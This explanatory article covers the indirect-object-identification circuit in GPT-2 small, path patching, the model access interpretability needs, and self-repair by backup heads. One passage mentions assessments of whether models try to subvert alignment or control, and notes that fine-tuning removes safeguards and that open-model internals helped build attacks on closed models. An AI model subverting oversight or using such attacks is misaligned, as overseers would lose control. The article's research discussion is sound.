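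Wang and colleagues next looked for what makes the Name Movers attend to "Mary". Another head can influence them through their values, keys or queries. The researchers set aside the values because the Name Movers seemed simply to copy whatever name they attend to, and the keys because "Mary" comes before the model has any information about the repetition. That left the queries at END, and by patching these they found the four S-Inhibition Heads.

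The argument about keys isn't conclusive. Because the position signal depends on where John first appeared, the Name Movers' keys must contain something that distinguishes the two names' positions. This information might come from the position vectors the model adds at the start, or other heads might write it. The search through the queries couldn't have found such heads.

Wang and colleagues patched the queries, keys and values of the S-Inhibition Heads. Patching the queries had no significant effect, and patching the values had the largest effect. The S-Inhibition Heads attend mainly to S2, so the heads that send them information were active at that position. Four of these stood out, and they were sorted by where they attend into two Duplicate Token Heads (0.1 and 3.0) and two Induction Heads (5.5 and 6.9). Patching the keys also identified the three fuzzy heads.

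By then, Wang and colleagues could use existing theory to guide the search. If 5.5 and 6.9 were induction heads, an earlier head had to be marking "went", and the mark had to reach them through their keys. They patched the Induction Heads' keys at that position and found 2.2 and 4.11, the two Previous Token Heads. Olsson and colleagues had also described a kind of induction that works through queries, but patching the queries at S2 had no significant effect.

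This was a demanding test for heads 2.2 and 4.11 because the measurement was still the logit difference at the end of the sentence. A change at "went" could affect that difference only by passing through the Induction Heads, then the S-Inhibition Heads, then the Name Movers.

The last row came from a check for missing heads. Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers, repeated the first experiment, and found the Backup Name Movers, which the original search had missed. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that inserting altered activations into a normal run finds every link in a chain where each link is necessary. It can miss components when either of two is enough, because altering one leaves the other working.

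This kind of search can miss heads in other ways too. Wang and colleagues described the effects in the main steps as large or significant without giving a numerical cut-off. They gave one only for the Backup Name Movers, 2%, and called it arbitrary. Many heads with tiny effects could therefore be important together without any of them being noticed individually. A missed head also hides the heads that feed into it. The second step traced back from the three Name Movers but not from the two Negative Name Movers, so a head that influences only the Negative Name Movers would be missing from the circuit.

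Path patching also doesn't explain what a head does. *The Same But Different* (2024), a comparison of circuits in models trained on different languages, calls it the most standard technique in mechanistic interpretability but notes that on its own it only identifies important heads. The class names came from the attention patterns and copying tests that followed each patching step.

### From causal mediation to path patching

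The idea of separating direct from indirect effects predates language models. Causal mediation analysis, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl helped to develop, splits the effect of a treatment into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, or mediator, and a part that doesn't. In one of Pearl's examples, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. A doctor may want to know how much of the outcome is due to the drug alone.

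In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this method to gender bias in GPT-2 and several other models. The treatment was a change of wording, such as from "The nurse said that" to "The man said that". The outcome was the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she", which rose from about 0.14 to about 13 in their example. The mediators were neurons and attention heads.

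To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, they left "nurse" in the sentence but gave the neuron the value it would have had with "man". If *y* is the original ratio and *y*\* the ratio after this replacement, the indirect effect is the average of *y*\*/*y* − 1 over many sentences. To measure the direct effect, they changed the word but kept the neuron at its original value. A researcher can run the same sentence through a model under both conditions, whereas a drug trial can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

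Vig and colleagues also found that intervening on the attention of 10 heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as intervening on all 144. They tested this on a set of sentences with pronouns that could refer to either of two people.

Ordinary activation patching measures what Vig and colleagues call the indirect effect, which includes all influence that passes through a component, whatever route it takes afterwards. Their direct effect is the influence of the *input* that bypasses the component. In the IOI work, a direct effect is the influence of a *head* that bypasses other heads. To measure this, Wang and colleagues had to intervene on what happens after the mediating component, which Vig and colleagues hadn't done.

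### Testing any set of paths

The IOI version of path patching handles one sender at a time. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who were also at Redwood Research, extended it to any set of paths from the input to the output. Their approach starts by writing the model so that each path has its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, that each add their output to the stream, the output is

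*G*(*x*) = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*

The input *x* appears four times, once for each path. Giving each copy its own label makes it possible to change one path without changing the others:

*G*<sub>T</sub>(*x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*₃) + *x*₂) + *f*₀(*x*₁) + *x*₀

To test the hypothesis that *f*₁ makes no use of what *f*₀ writes, a researcher alters *x*₃, the copy of the input where the relevant path starts, leaves the other three copies alone and checks whether the output changes. This is a deterministic version of what Pearl called a path-specific effect.

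The logic is the reverse of the search for the IOI heads. Wang and colleagues altered a path to see whether it mattered. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues alter all the paths that a hypothesis calls unimportant, and expect nothing to happen. They score the hypothesis by how much does happen:

proportion explained = 1 − (average change from altering the "unimportant" paths) / (average change under a baseline hypothesis)

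They tried this on the two induction heads in a small model with two layers and no MLPs. The baseline was the hypothesis that these heads don't matter. The simple account, in which a previous-token head supplies the keys and everything else comes straight from the tokens, explained only 28% of the heads' effect on the model's loss. The figure rose to 73.5% after they allowed for several recent tokens instead of one, and for one head's tendency to copy words that tend to recur. The heads in GPT-2 small may differ, but this result is a reason for caution about the induction step in the IOI circuit. The evidence there shows that the Previous Token Heads matter, but it doesn't rule out other contributions.

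Testing every path separately isn't feasible except in very small models, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*). In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through any one of 12 heads or skip them all, then go through the MLP or skip it. That makes 26 options per layer and about 10<sup>17</sup> paths overall, even without counting token positions or separating queries, keys and values.

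Miller and colleagues also distinguish between intervening on a node (a component's whole output), an edge (what one component receives from another) and a complete path. They note that the IOI work used paths to discover the circuit but whole nodes to evaluate it. The experiments that found the heads therefore targeted connections more specifically than the ones that tested the finished circuit.

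*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) observes that path patching, as researchers normally use it, intervenes on a group of paths that share certain connections rather than on one complete path. When Wang and colleagues patched the route from head 8.6 to the Name Movers' queries, for example, the change covered everything that had reached 8.6 by any route. The paper proposes a method called Isolating Path Effects, which follows one complete path from input to output. This method recovered the known IOI circuit, which is some reassurance that the order of the original search and its grouping of paths didn't badly distort the results.

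### What later work on patching recommended

Zhang and Nanda tested many of these choices systematically, partly on IOI. Some earlier researchers had added random noise, but Zhang and Nanda's first recommendation was to replace words with similar words instead. On normal IOI sentences, the Name Movers' attention to the indirect object averaged 0.58. With noise added at S2, it fell to 0.26, and their attention to S1 was 0.21, a split that the model doesn't normally produce on this task.

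Noise also made the model's behaviour harder to repair. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads' values after a swap of names gave a score of 1.04, where 1 is full recovery of the logit difference. After noise, the score was only 0.49, presumably because the noise had also reached the Name Movers by other routes. Under noise, the fuzzy Duplicate Token Head 0.10 appeared to hurt performance, whereas Wang and colleagues had found that it helps.

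They also advised against measuring the probability of the right answer. When they used three unrelated names as the altered input, the original indirect object had a probability of only 0.05%. Restoring a Negative Name Mover should lower this probability, but it had almost no room to fall, so they detected neither of the two Negative Name Movers. With logit difference, they could detect both. The problem is less severe when patching from the altered sentence into the original, as Wang and colleagues did, because the right name starts at about 49% and can move either way.

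Zhang and Nanda also recommended trying changes to different words in tasks like this, since each change can reveal different heads. Wang and colleagues had already followed most of these recommendations, using natural replacement names and measuring the logit difference. But they used only one kind of altered sentence to find the heads, and Zhang and Nanda's results on the Name Movers show that this choice can matter a lot.

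## Which steps needed access to weights and activations?

Wang and colleagues could run all of their experiments because OpenAI had published GPT-2 small's weights. Downloading a model's weights gives every kind of access to it, but the study didn't use every kind. For most of the study, they ran the model and changed values inside it. A few steps used the weights directly, and two needed only the model's output.

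### Five kinds of access

It helps to separate five things that a researcher might be able to do with a model:

1. Get outputs. The researcher sends in text and gets back a continuation, perhaps with probabilities for the next token.
2. Read activations, such as how much attention head 9.9 pays to "Mary".
3. Change activations partway through a run and let the model carry on from there.
4. Read parameters, such as a head's OV matrix.
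5. Compute gradients, which give the rate at which an output would change with each activation or weight. Training relies on them, and so do many methods for finding inputs that make a model fail.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) uses a coarser scale. Black-box access means outputs only, white-box access means full access, including the ability to train the model further, and grey-box access is anything in between. The paper lists mechanistic interpretability as impossible with grey-box access. But grey-box access, as the paper defines it, can include neuron activations, and some of the IOI work needed little more than that, so the grey-box category is worth dividing further.

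The table sorts the steps of the study by the access they needed.

| Step | Outputs | Read activations | Change activations | Read parameters | Gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit difference and accuracy on 100,000 sentences | ✓ | | | | |
| Misleading sentences that mention Mary again | ✓ | | | | |
| Attention patterns on IOI sentences, web text and random tokens | | ✓ | | | |
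| Comparing a Name Mover's attention with what it writes | | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Testing whether Induction Heads copy random tokens | | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Copy scores | | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Zero ablation (rejected as noisy) | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
| Mean ablation, including the tests of the finished circuit | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Activation patching to separate the position and token signals | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Path patching of heads and MLPs | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |

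Ablation and patching also require access to the model's outputs, because Wang and colleagues measured the result as a logit difference. They also took a first look at the larger GPT-2 medium to see which heads affect the logits directly and where those heads attend. That presumably required the same kinds of access as path patching and reading attention patterns.

A researcher could have found some of the heads just by reading weights and activations. They could estimate how strongly each head favours Mary over John from the head's term in the final residual stream and the two names' unembedding vectors. This would probably have picked out the three Name Movers and the two Negative Name Movers. It would have missed the S-Inhibition Heads, because they act through the Name Movers. A researcher could see where the S-Inhibition Heads attend, but would have to change their output to learn that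 the Name Movers depend on it.

Parameters mattered less than the phrase "open weights" might suggest. Wang and colleagues used the OV and unembedding matrices to compute the copy score, but someone who could read and change activations could get the same score indirectly, without seeing either matrix. They would feed the head the early residual stream at a name, force all its attention onto that name, and pass only the head's output through the last steps of the model.

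Wang and colleagues did not have time for the checks that would have relied most on parameters. Merullo and colleagues' later work on pointers did depend on parameters.

No step used gradients. Wang and colleagues even searched by trial for sets of heads that would expose gaps in their circuit, ablating candidates and keeping whichever made the gap largest. Gradients could have saved effort by approximating the effects of many patches from a few runs, but the approximation is sometimes poor.

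### How many interventions does one sweep take?

Path patching avoids that approximation at the price of many more runs. Wang and colleagues don't report how many they made, but a rough count for one sweep, with every head as the sender in turn, is simple. They averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences, and each pair needs two patched passes per head:

144 heads × 200 pairs × 2 passes = 57,600 patched passes

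The two unpatched passes add only 400, since one run of a sentence provides the outputs of all the heads. The total for a given sweep could well be lower. When the receiver is the logits, the second patched pass is unnecessary, which halves the count. When the receiver is an earlier head, the heads in later layers can't affect it and don't need testing.

That many interventions still takes little computing. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, timed activation patching on a batch of 32 IOI sentences in GPT-2 XL, a model about 12 times the size of GPT-2 small. The patching took about 0.07 seconds on a machine with four high-end graphics cards. At that rate, 57,600 passes would take a little over two minutes, though path patching would be slower because it involves more bookkeeping. One ordinary graphics card is enough for GPT-2 small, so hardware was not the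 main obstacle to a study like this one. The researchers needed to alter the model's activations tens of thousands of times, look at the result, and start again with a different receiver.

### What could a text interface have shown?

A researcher could have measured most of the behaviour through an interface that returned only GPT-2 small's five most likely next tokens and their probabilities. The right name has a mean probability of 49%, so it would usually be on the list. The wrong name, at roughly 1.4%, would sometimes be missing. In those cases the researcher would know which name the model prefers, but would have only a lower limit for the logit difference.

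The researcher could also have learned something about the rule the model follows by rewording the sentences. They could have swapped the first two names, replaced the second "John" with a new name, or mentioned Mary a second time, and the results would suggest that the model favours the name that isn't repeated. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found their misleading sentences this way, without knowing the circuit.

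But rewording the prompts could not have identified a head. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping all the weights of heads 9.6 and 9.9 would leave the model's output the same for every possible text (apart from rounding errors). Nobody could therefore distinguish the two heads using only text and output probabilities. Networks with quite different internals can also give the same answers. The Backup Name Movers are even harder to identify with prompts, because their characteristic behaviour appears when the Name Movers are ablated, which a prompt can't do.

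The experiment that separated the position signal from the token signal also needed access to activations. It inserted the S-Inhibition Heads' output from one sentence into a run of the model on another, and no single sentence puts the model in that state.

Altering the run is also, in a way, the method's main weakness, because an altered run never occurs in normal use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for testing outputs partly on these grounds. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and counts it as an advantage that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That seems correct for measuring how often GPT-2 small prefers the right name, and the 99.3% figure does not depend on the circuit analysis.

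Casper and colleagues reply that a finite number of queries can reveal failures, but can't rule them out on untested sentences without further assumptions. A researcher who understands the mechanism can predict how the model will behave on whole classes of input. In the IOI case, they can predict that the model will have trouble when both names are repeated. This is a modest example because the misleading sentences were easy to find anyway, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet scaled such thorough analysis to large models.

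### Running the experiments on someone else's computer

*NNsight and NDIF* describes a way for researchers to change a model's activations without having the weights on their own machine. NNsight is a software library, and NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, is a computing service with funding from the US National Science Foundation. The researcher writes a short program specifying which activations to read or replace. NNsight turns the program into a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF, which runs the model with those operations inserted and returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

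According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, this can express any experiment a researcher could write with the usual tools for a model on their own computer. It includes gradients and changes to a copy of the weights, so it covers every row of the table above. They benchmarked activation patching on IOI sentences, and the server could compute the logit difference and send back only that number.

In 2021, before NDIF existed, Anthropic had an internal system called Garçon that let its researchers inspect and alter large models on a remote cluster. So a company's own staff, at least, could technically study a model's internals remotely before the IOI paper came out. Garçon let users run arbitrary code, which made sharing a model unsafe, so each user needed a separate copy. NDIF accepts only graphs of operations, and many users can share one copy.

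A service like this makes work on large models much cheaper. Just loading a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of graphics memory, spread over many machines. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, remote execution was faster than loading a model locally once it had more than about 3 billion parameters. GPT-2 small is far below that size, so running its experiments remotely would take longer.

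Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, even though much better open models were available. They suggest that engineering difficulties are part of the reason. Some researchers may prefer small models because they are easier to understand, and precedents like the IOI paper would encourage that preference. In either case, publishing the weights of a large model doesn't mean that many people outside companies will examine its internals.

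NDIF users can run only models whose providers have authorised them, and these don't include closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. In its present form, NDIF can't replace open weights, because it depends on someone having released them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer the same kind of access to their own models while keeping the weights secret, and urge them to do so. By their summary, a 2023 report by Bucknall and Trager had already called for "structured" access, meaning research interfaces that reveal more about a model than commercial ones do.

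Casper and colleagues, who include Bucknall, call the most permissive version of this "de facto white-box" access, in which a researcher can run any process on the model but can't copy its parameters. They list mechanistic interpretability among the techniques it allows. If they are right, someone could have done the whole IOI study on a model with secret weights through a flexible enough interface.

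Casper and colleagues warn that access to some combinations of weights and activations may be enough to reconstruct the weights. For example, a head's OV matrix is a linear map from 768 numbers to 768 numbers, so someone who can choose its inputs and read its outputs could in principle reconstruct the matrix from 768 suitable inputs. The indirect way of computing a copy score uses this same ability. A developer would therefore have to limit how much a user can read, or watch for suspicious patterns of requests. Casper and colleagues describe the design of such interfaces as an open problem.

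They also discuss giving researchers a mock version of the model, on which they could develop tests before submitting them to run on the real one. GPT-2 small might serve as the mock for a larger model with a similar design. This arrangement would suit an experiment with a fixed plan, such as measuring a circuit's faithfulness, but it would suit the search for the circuit less well, because each sweep depended on which heads the previous one had found and where those heads attended. If a developer had to approve every submission, the researchers would have had to wait at each step.

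### Access granted by the developer

The other route is to let outsiders work inside the company. OpenAI and Anthropic started doing this in late 2026, though mainly to assess risks, not to support basic research.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), assessors can receive model checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will place researchers at OpenAI to "analyze model internals", which must involve at least reading activations or parameters. Work like the IOI study would also require changing them.

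The other three have tasks that depend less on internals. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, will sample from checkpoints and go through records of a large training run to look for misbehaviour. A checkpoint contains all of a model's weights, but someone with permission to sample from it may see only text. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project at OpenAI in which a team of six will investigate whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them.

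OpenAI's programme grants one assessor access to internals, but it is less clear whether Anthropic's does. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. Those tools might let them read or change activations, but employee-like access doesn't establish this, since a company can keep most of its employees away from the weights.

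The most obvious difference from downloading a model is that outsiders need permission. Redwood Research studied GPT-2 small without having to ask OpenAI for anything. Under the new programmes, OpenAI decides who gets access, for how long and to study what. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers' complaint that these terms fall far short of the employee-level access promised by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

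The limits on publication may matter even more for a study of a circuit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how such limits can work. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, to remove information that could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Under a similar agreement with Apollo Research, OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not for a finding to be removed just because it's unfavourable.

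A risk assessment can still be useful after this kind of redaction, because readers who trust the assessor learn the conclusion. Redaction would have damaged the IOI paper much more, because its contribution is largely evidence about which heads matter, where they attend and what happens when someone patches them. A company might regard even the number of layers and heads in a current model as confidential. If the researchers could report only that they had found a circuit that accounts for most of the behaviour, nobody else could check the claim or learn much from it.

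If the model had been closed, follow-up work would also have been harder once the first team's access ended. Wang and colleagues left it unclear what the position signal measures, and Kissane and colleagues investigated it two years later without needing anyone's approval. They would otherwise have had to negotiate their own access, and the company might have retired the model by then.

### Do the weights have to be public?

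There are serious reasons not to publish the weights of a capable model. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further training on a small number of harmful examples removed nearly all of a model's safeguards against harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can do the same, and a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Open weights can also make other models easier to attack. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using an open model's internals, then trying the attacks on the closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues want to widen access, but they also warn that greater transparency could help people exploit a model's vulnerabilities.

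Developers also have commercial reasons to restrict access, and these sometimes overlap with safety reasons. Anthropic withholds some information relevant to its safety work because it could be useful to malicious actors or commercially sensitive. GPT-2 small raises little concern on either count, because it's far too weak to be dangerous and far too old to be a trade secret. Releasing it made research possible at little risk, which can't be assumed of a model thousands of times larger.

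Granting access on site avoids most of the danger. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that working on site lets outside assessors look deeper under stronger security controls. Casper and colleagues make a similar point with examples from other fields, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear facilities. They think legal duties of confidentiality could reduce the risk of leaks from auditors to about the level a company already accepts from its employees.

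As the table shows, the IOI study used neither gradients nor further training, which people use to strip out safeguards and to construct many of the strongest attacks. A company could therefore let outsiders carry out a similar search without publishing the model, through an interface that only reads and changes activations. This wouldn't be entirely safe, because some attacks work directly on activations and users might reconstruct the weights.

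In 2022 this option was hypothetical for anyone outside the large companies. More than a year later, Casper and colleagues found that, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading closed models had relied on black-box access and limited documentation. The IOI study therefore needed open weights in practice, although its operations don't require them in principle.

The hardest thing to replace is the ability of any outsider to repeat the work. Anyone who doubts that head 9.9 copies names can download GPT-2 small and test it the same afternoon. If a company instead grants access to a few people, they can check its claims, but their readers have to trust them. GovAI recommends that embedded assessors publish detailed reports at least every quarter, which would help, but readers still couldn't run the model themselves. A hosted service would come closer to public weights if any qualified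 researcher could use it and the company kept old models available for years.

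## Why did the model still work when its main heads were removed?

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers while checking for missing heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4. The drop should have been much larger, because these heads copy the right name to the output.

Several heads that had raised the logit difference only slightly in the intact model became the main contributors to it. Of the two Negative Name Movers, one lowered the logit difference less than before, and the other, 10.7, raised it. Researchers now use the term "self-repair" for this kind of compensation by later components.

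### The eight backups

Some of the heads that stood out after the ablation were S-Inhibition Heads, which were already in the circuit. Wang and colleagues classed the eight others above an arbitrary 2% cut-off as Backup Name Mover Heads. They say the exact choice of heads makes little difference to the circuit's performance.

In the intact model, these eight heads don't all behave alike:

| Heads | Attend mainly to | Effect on the logits |
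| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | IO, much as the Name Movers do | Raise Mary's |
| 10.2, 11.9 | IO and S1 equally | Raise both names' |
| 11.2 | S1 | Raises John's |
| 9.7 | S2 | Lowers John's |

The paper is inconsistent about head 9.7. The main text describes it as copying S2, while the appendix describes it as writing negatively. The appendix's description fits the head's role as a backup better, since lowering John's logit helps Mary. Head 11.2 is also odd, because copying John works against the right answer. It presumably attends more to Mary once the Name Movers are removed.

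Ablating the Name Movers can't change the output of heads 9.0 and 9.7. These heads are in the same layer as Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9, and one layer before 10.0, so they read the residual stream before any Name Mover has written to it. Their measured effect on the logits can still change, because the later MLPs and the final layer normalisation receive a different stream.

### Why this makes ablation misleading

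Researchers often judge a component's importance by how much worse the model does without it. Self-repair can distort this measure, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Each entry is a contribution to the logit difference.

| Component | Intact model | Name Mover ablated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name Mover | +3.0 | 0 |
| Negative head | −1.0 | 0 |
| Backup head | 0 | +1.7 |
| Everything else | +1.5 | +1.5 |
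| Total | 3.5 | 3.2 |

The total falls by 0.3, which makes the Name Mover's contribution look a tenth of its actual size. The backup head looks useless because ablating it in the intact model would change nothing.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures self-repair as the actual change in the output minus the change in the ablated head's direct contribution. Here that is −0.3 − (−3.0) = 2.7, of which 1.0 comes from the negative head and 1.7 from the backup.

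They think the problem is less serious for finding circuits than it might seem. A researcher only needs to know whether a head matters, and a few heads usually matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even after partial repair. But they warn that borderline heads could be misclassified, and that repair may be complete on some narrow tasks. Repair is nearly complete on IOI, where the loss is only 5%.

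### Was dropout the cause?

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero. A network trained this way can't rely too heavily on any one component, so it would benefit from having backups.

Eight months later, in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In one example, ablating layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the model's top answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

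The late MLPs also contributed to the recovery because they normally lowered the logit of the model's top answer, and did so less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92% of the variance in the changes between the intact and ablated model, and nearly all of the compensation came from the MLPs.

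They concluded that they had disproved the dropout hypothesis. They had shown that self-repair can develop without dropout, but this was in a different model on a different task, and dropout could still have encouraged it in GPT-2 small. Evidence closer to the original case came from Pythia, a family of open models. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) noted that the Pythia models they examined were also trained without dropout, and found one of the mechanisms behind self-repair there, though in a weaker form than in GPT-2. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) later measured self-repair in Pythia models on IOI itself, so dropout isn't necessary even for this task. None of these studies tested whether dropout makes self-repair stronger by comparing two models that differed only in dropout.

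McGrath and colleagues offered an alternative explanation as a conjecture. If training occasionally breaks a component by accident, this "natural dropout" would also favour networks with spare components.

### How head 10.7 suppresses copying

McDougall and colleagues explained the part of the recovery that involves the Negative Name Movers. They studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it mainly does one thing, which they call copy suppression. In the IOI example it works like this:

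1. Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9 write "Mary" to the stream at END, so by the end of layer 9 the model is already predicting "Mary".
2. Head 10.7 computes its query from this stream. The query matches the key of any earlier token that the model is currently predicting, so the head attends to "Mary".
3. Its OV matrix turns "Mary" into a vector that lowers Mary's logit.

Ablating the Name Movers largely prevents the first step. Head 10.7 is then much less likely to attend to "Mary", so the penalty on her name shrinks or disappears. The logit difference therefore falls by less than the Name Movers had contributed.

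On IOI this head only hurts performance, because the copied name it suppresses is correct. In other text it's often useful. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, earlier components predict "love" because it has just appeared, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions where head 10.7 affected the model's output most, and 80% of the sample were cases of copy suppression.

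The weights support both the second and the third step. To test the second, each token's unembedding vector was used as the query, imitating a residual stream in which the model is predicting that token. The best-matching key was the one for the same token in 95.7% of cases. The match was much worse when the query represented a token that was merely present, so the head doesn't simply look for repeated words. For the third step, attending to a token puts that token among the 10 whose logits the head lowers most for 84.7% of the vocabulary.

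To estimate how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else it does. They kept its output only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered those tokens' logits. They replaced the rest with averages. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, using a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions (KL divergence):

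effect explained = 1 − (change when only copy suppression remains) / (change when the head's direct effect is averaged out)

This came to 76.9% on web text. That is impressive for a single head, but the figure drops to 45% if the comparison uses the absolute change in the model's loss at each token. Many other heads in the last three layers also scored above 50% on parts of the same test, so a fairly high score doesn't by itself show that a head does copy suppression. The explanation of where 10.7 attends is also less complete than that of what it writes. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed its attention using only the predicted tokens' unembedding vectors, they recovered just 25% of its effect, or 61% after several adjustments.

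For IOI, they ablated the Name Movers and measured how much each later component's contribution changed. A component's share of the self-repair is its change divided by the sum of the changes over all later components. The two Negative Name Movers together accounted for 39%.

Copy suppression doesn't fully explain why head 10.7's effect became positive in the original experiment. Weaker suppression of Mary would raise the head's contribution to zero at most. The head must lower John's logit more than Mary's for its contribution to be positive.

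### What the backups respond to

McDougall and colleagues found from the model's weights that when a Name Mover copies a name, its output makes the negative heads attend more to that name and the Backup Name Movers attend less. When the Name Movers are removed, the backups attend to the name more and copy it more strongly.

Most backup heads must respond mainly to something in the Name Movers' output other than the direction that raises Mary's logit. McDougall and colleagues removed that direction from the output before it reached the later heads' queries, and most backup heads hardly changed their contribution. The researchers couldn't identify the signal these heads do respond to.

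Rushing and Nanda doubt that the backups are a separate kind of head. On ordinary text, they saw these heads move names without any ablation. The backups also started moving names on IOI when they received the stream that the Name Movers normally read. They therefore suggest that several heads can do the same job. The first head to do it may also leave a signal that the job is done, and a later head does it if that signal is missing.

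This would make self-repair a side effect of how the model normally divides up work. The explanation fits the name-copying heads well, but Rushing and Nanda point out that it is incomplete, because previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have such replacements.

### Repair through layer normalisation

Some self-repair happens even when no later head or MLP responds. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the final stream by a number *S* that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head that agrees with the rest of the stream usually makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, *S*′, which amplifies everything that remains. For a head with no later components to influence, Rushing and Nanda derive

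change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and ablating the head makes *S*/*S*′ equal to 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda tested several families of models on general text, ablating one head at a time and looking at the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most. Layer normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers. They treat this figure as a rough indication because self-repair varied enormously between tokens: sometimes there was almost none, and sometimes the model did better without the head. The MLPs also compensated, often through a few neurons. In Llama-7B, the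 most responsive of the final MLP layer's 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases examined.

Normalisation probably matters less for IOI, because the usual measure is a difference between two logits. The same 2% change in scale would add only 0.07 to a difference of 3.5. Gupta and colleagues' breakdown of self-repair on IOI in GPT-2 XL is consistent with this. After they ablated the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name, downstream changes restored 0.97 logits. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and all other heads and MLPs for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. Copy suppression's share is about a third, not far from the 39% in GPT-2 small.

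### Does anything switch on?

Two papers from 2026 gradually weakened the main heads to test whether a "backup" head stays idle until another head fails, as the name suggests.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) scaled the output of GPT-2 small's main IOI heads down to zero in four equal steps. The logit difference fell only from 2.58 to 2.36. At each step, the paper also measured how much further ablating a known backup head reduced the logit difference. This reduction was 0.047 in the intact model and rose to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 over the four steps. So the backups contributed a little even in the intact model, and their importance grew steadily with no sign of a threshold.

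Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is the release of an opposition that is present all along. They paired each IOI sentence with one in which the two names were exchanged, then shifted the outputs of Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9 from their normal values towards those from the other sentence. They describe the shift with a number λ, which is 1 for the normal output, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for a complete swap. According to their model, a later head's contribution *E* to the right answer follows a straight line:

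*E*(λ) = *a* + γλ

Here *a* is the part that doesn't depend on the Name Movers. A negative γ means the head helps the right answer more as the Name Movers' signal gets weaker. A head that switched on only after a failure would show a flat line, then a rise.

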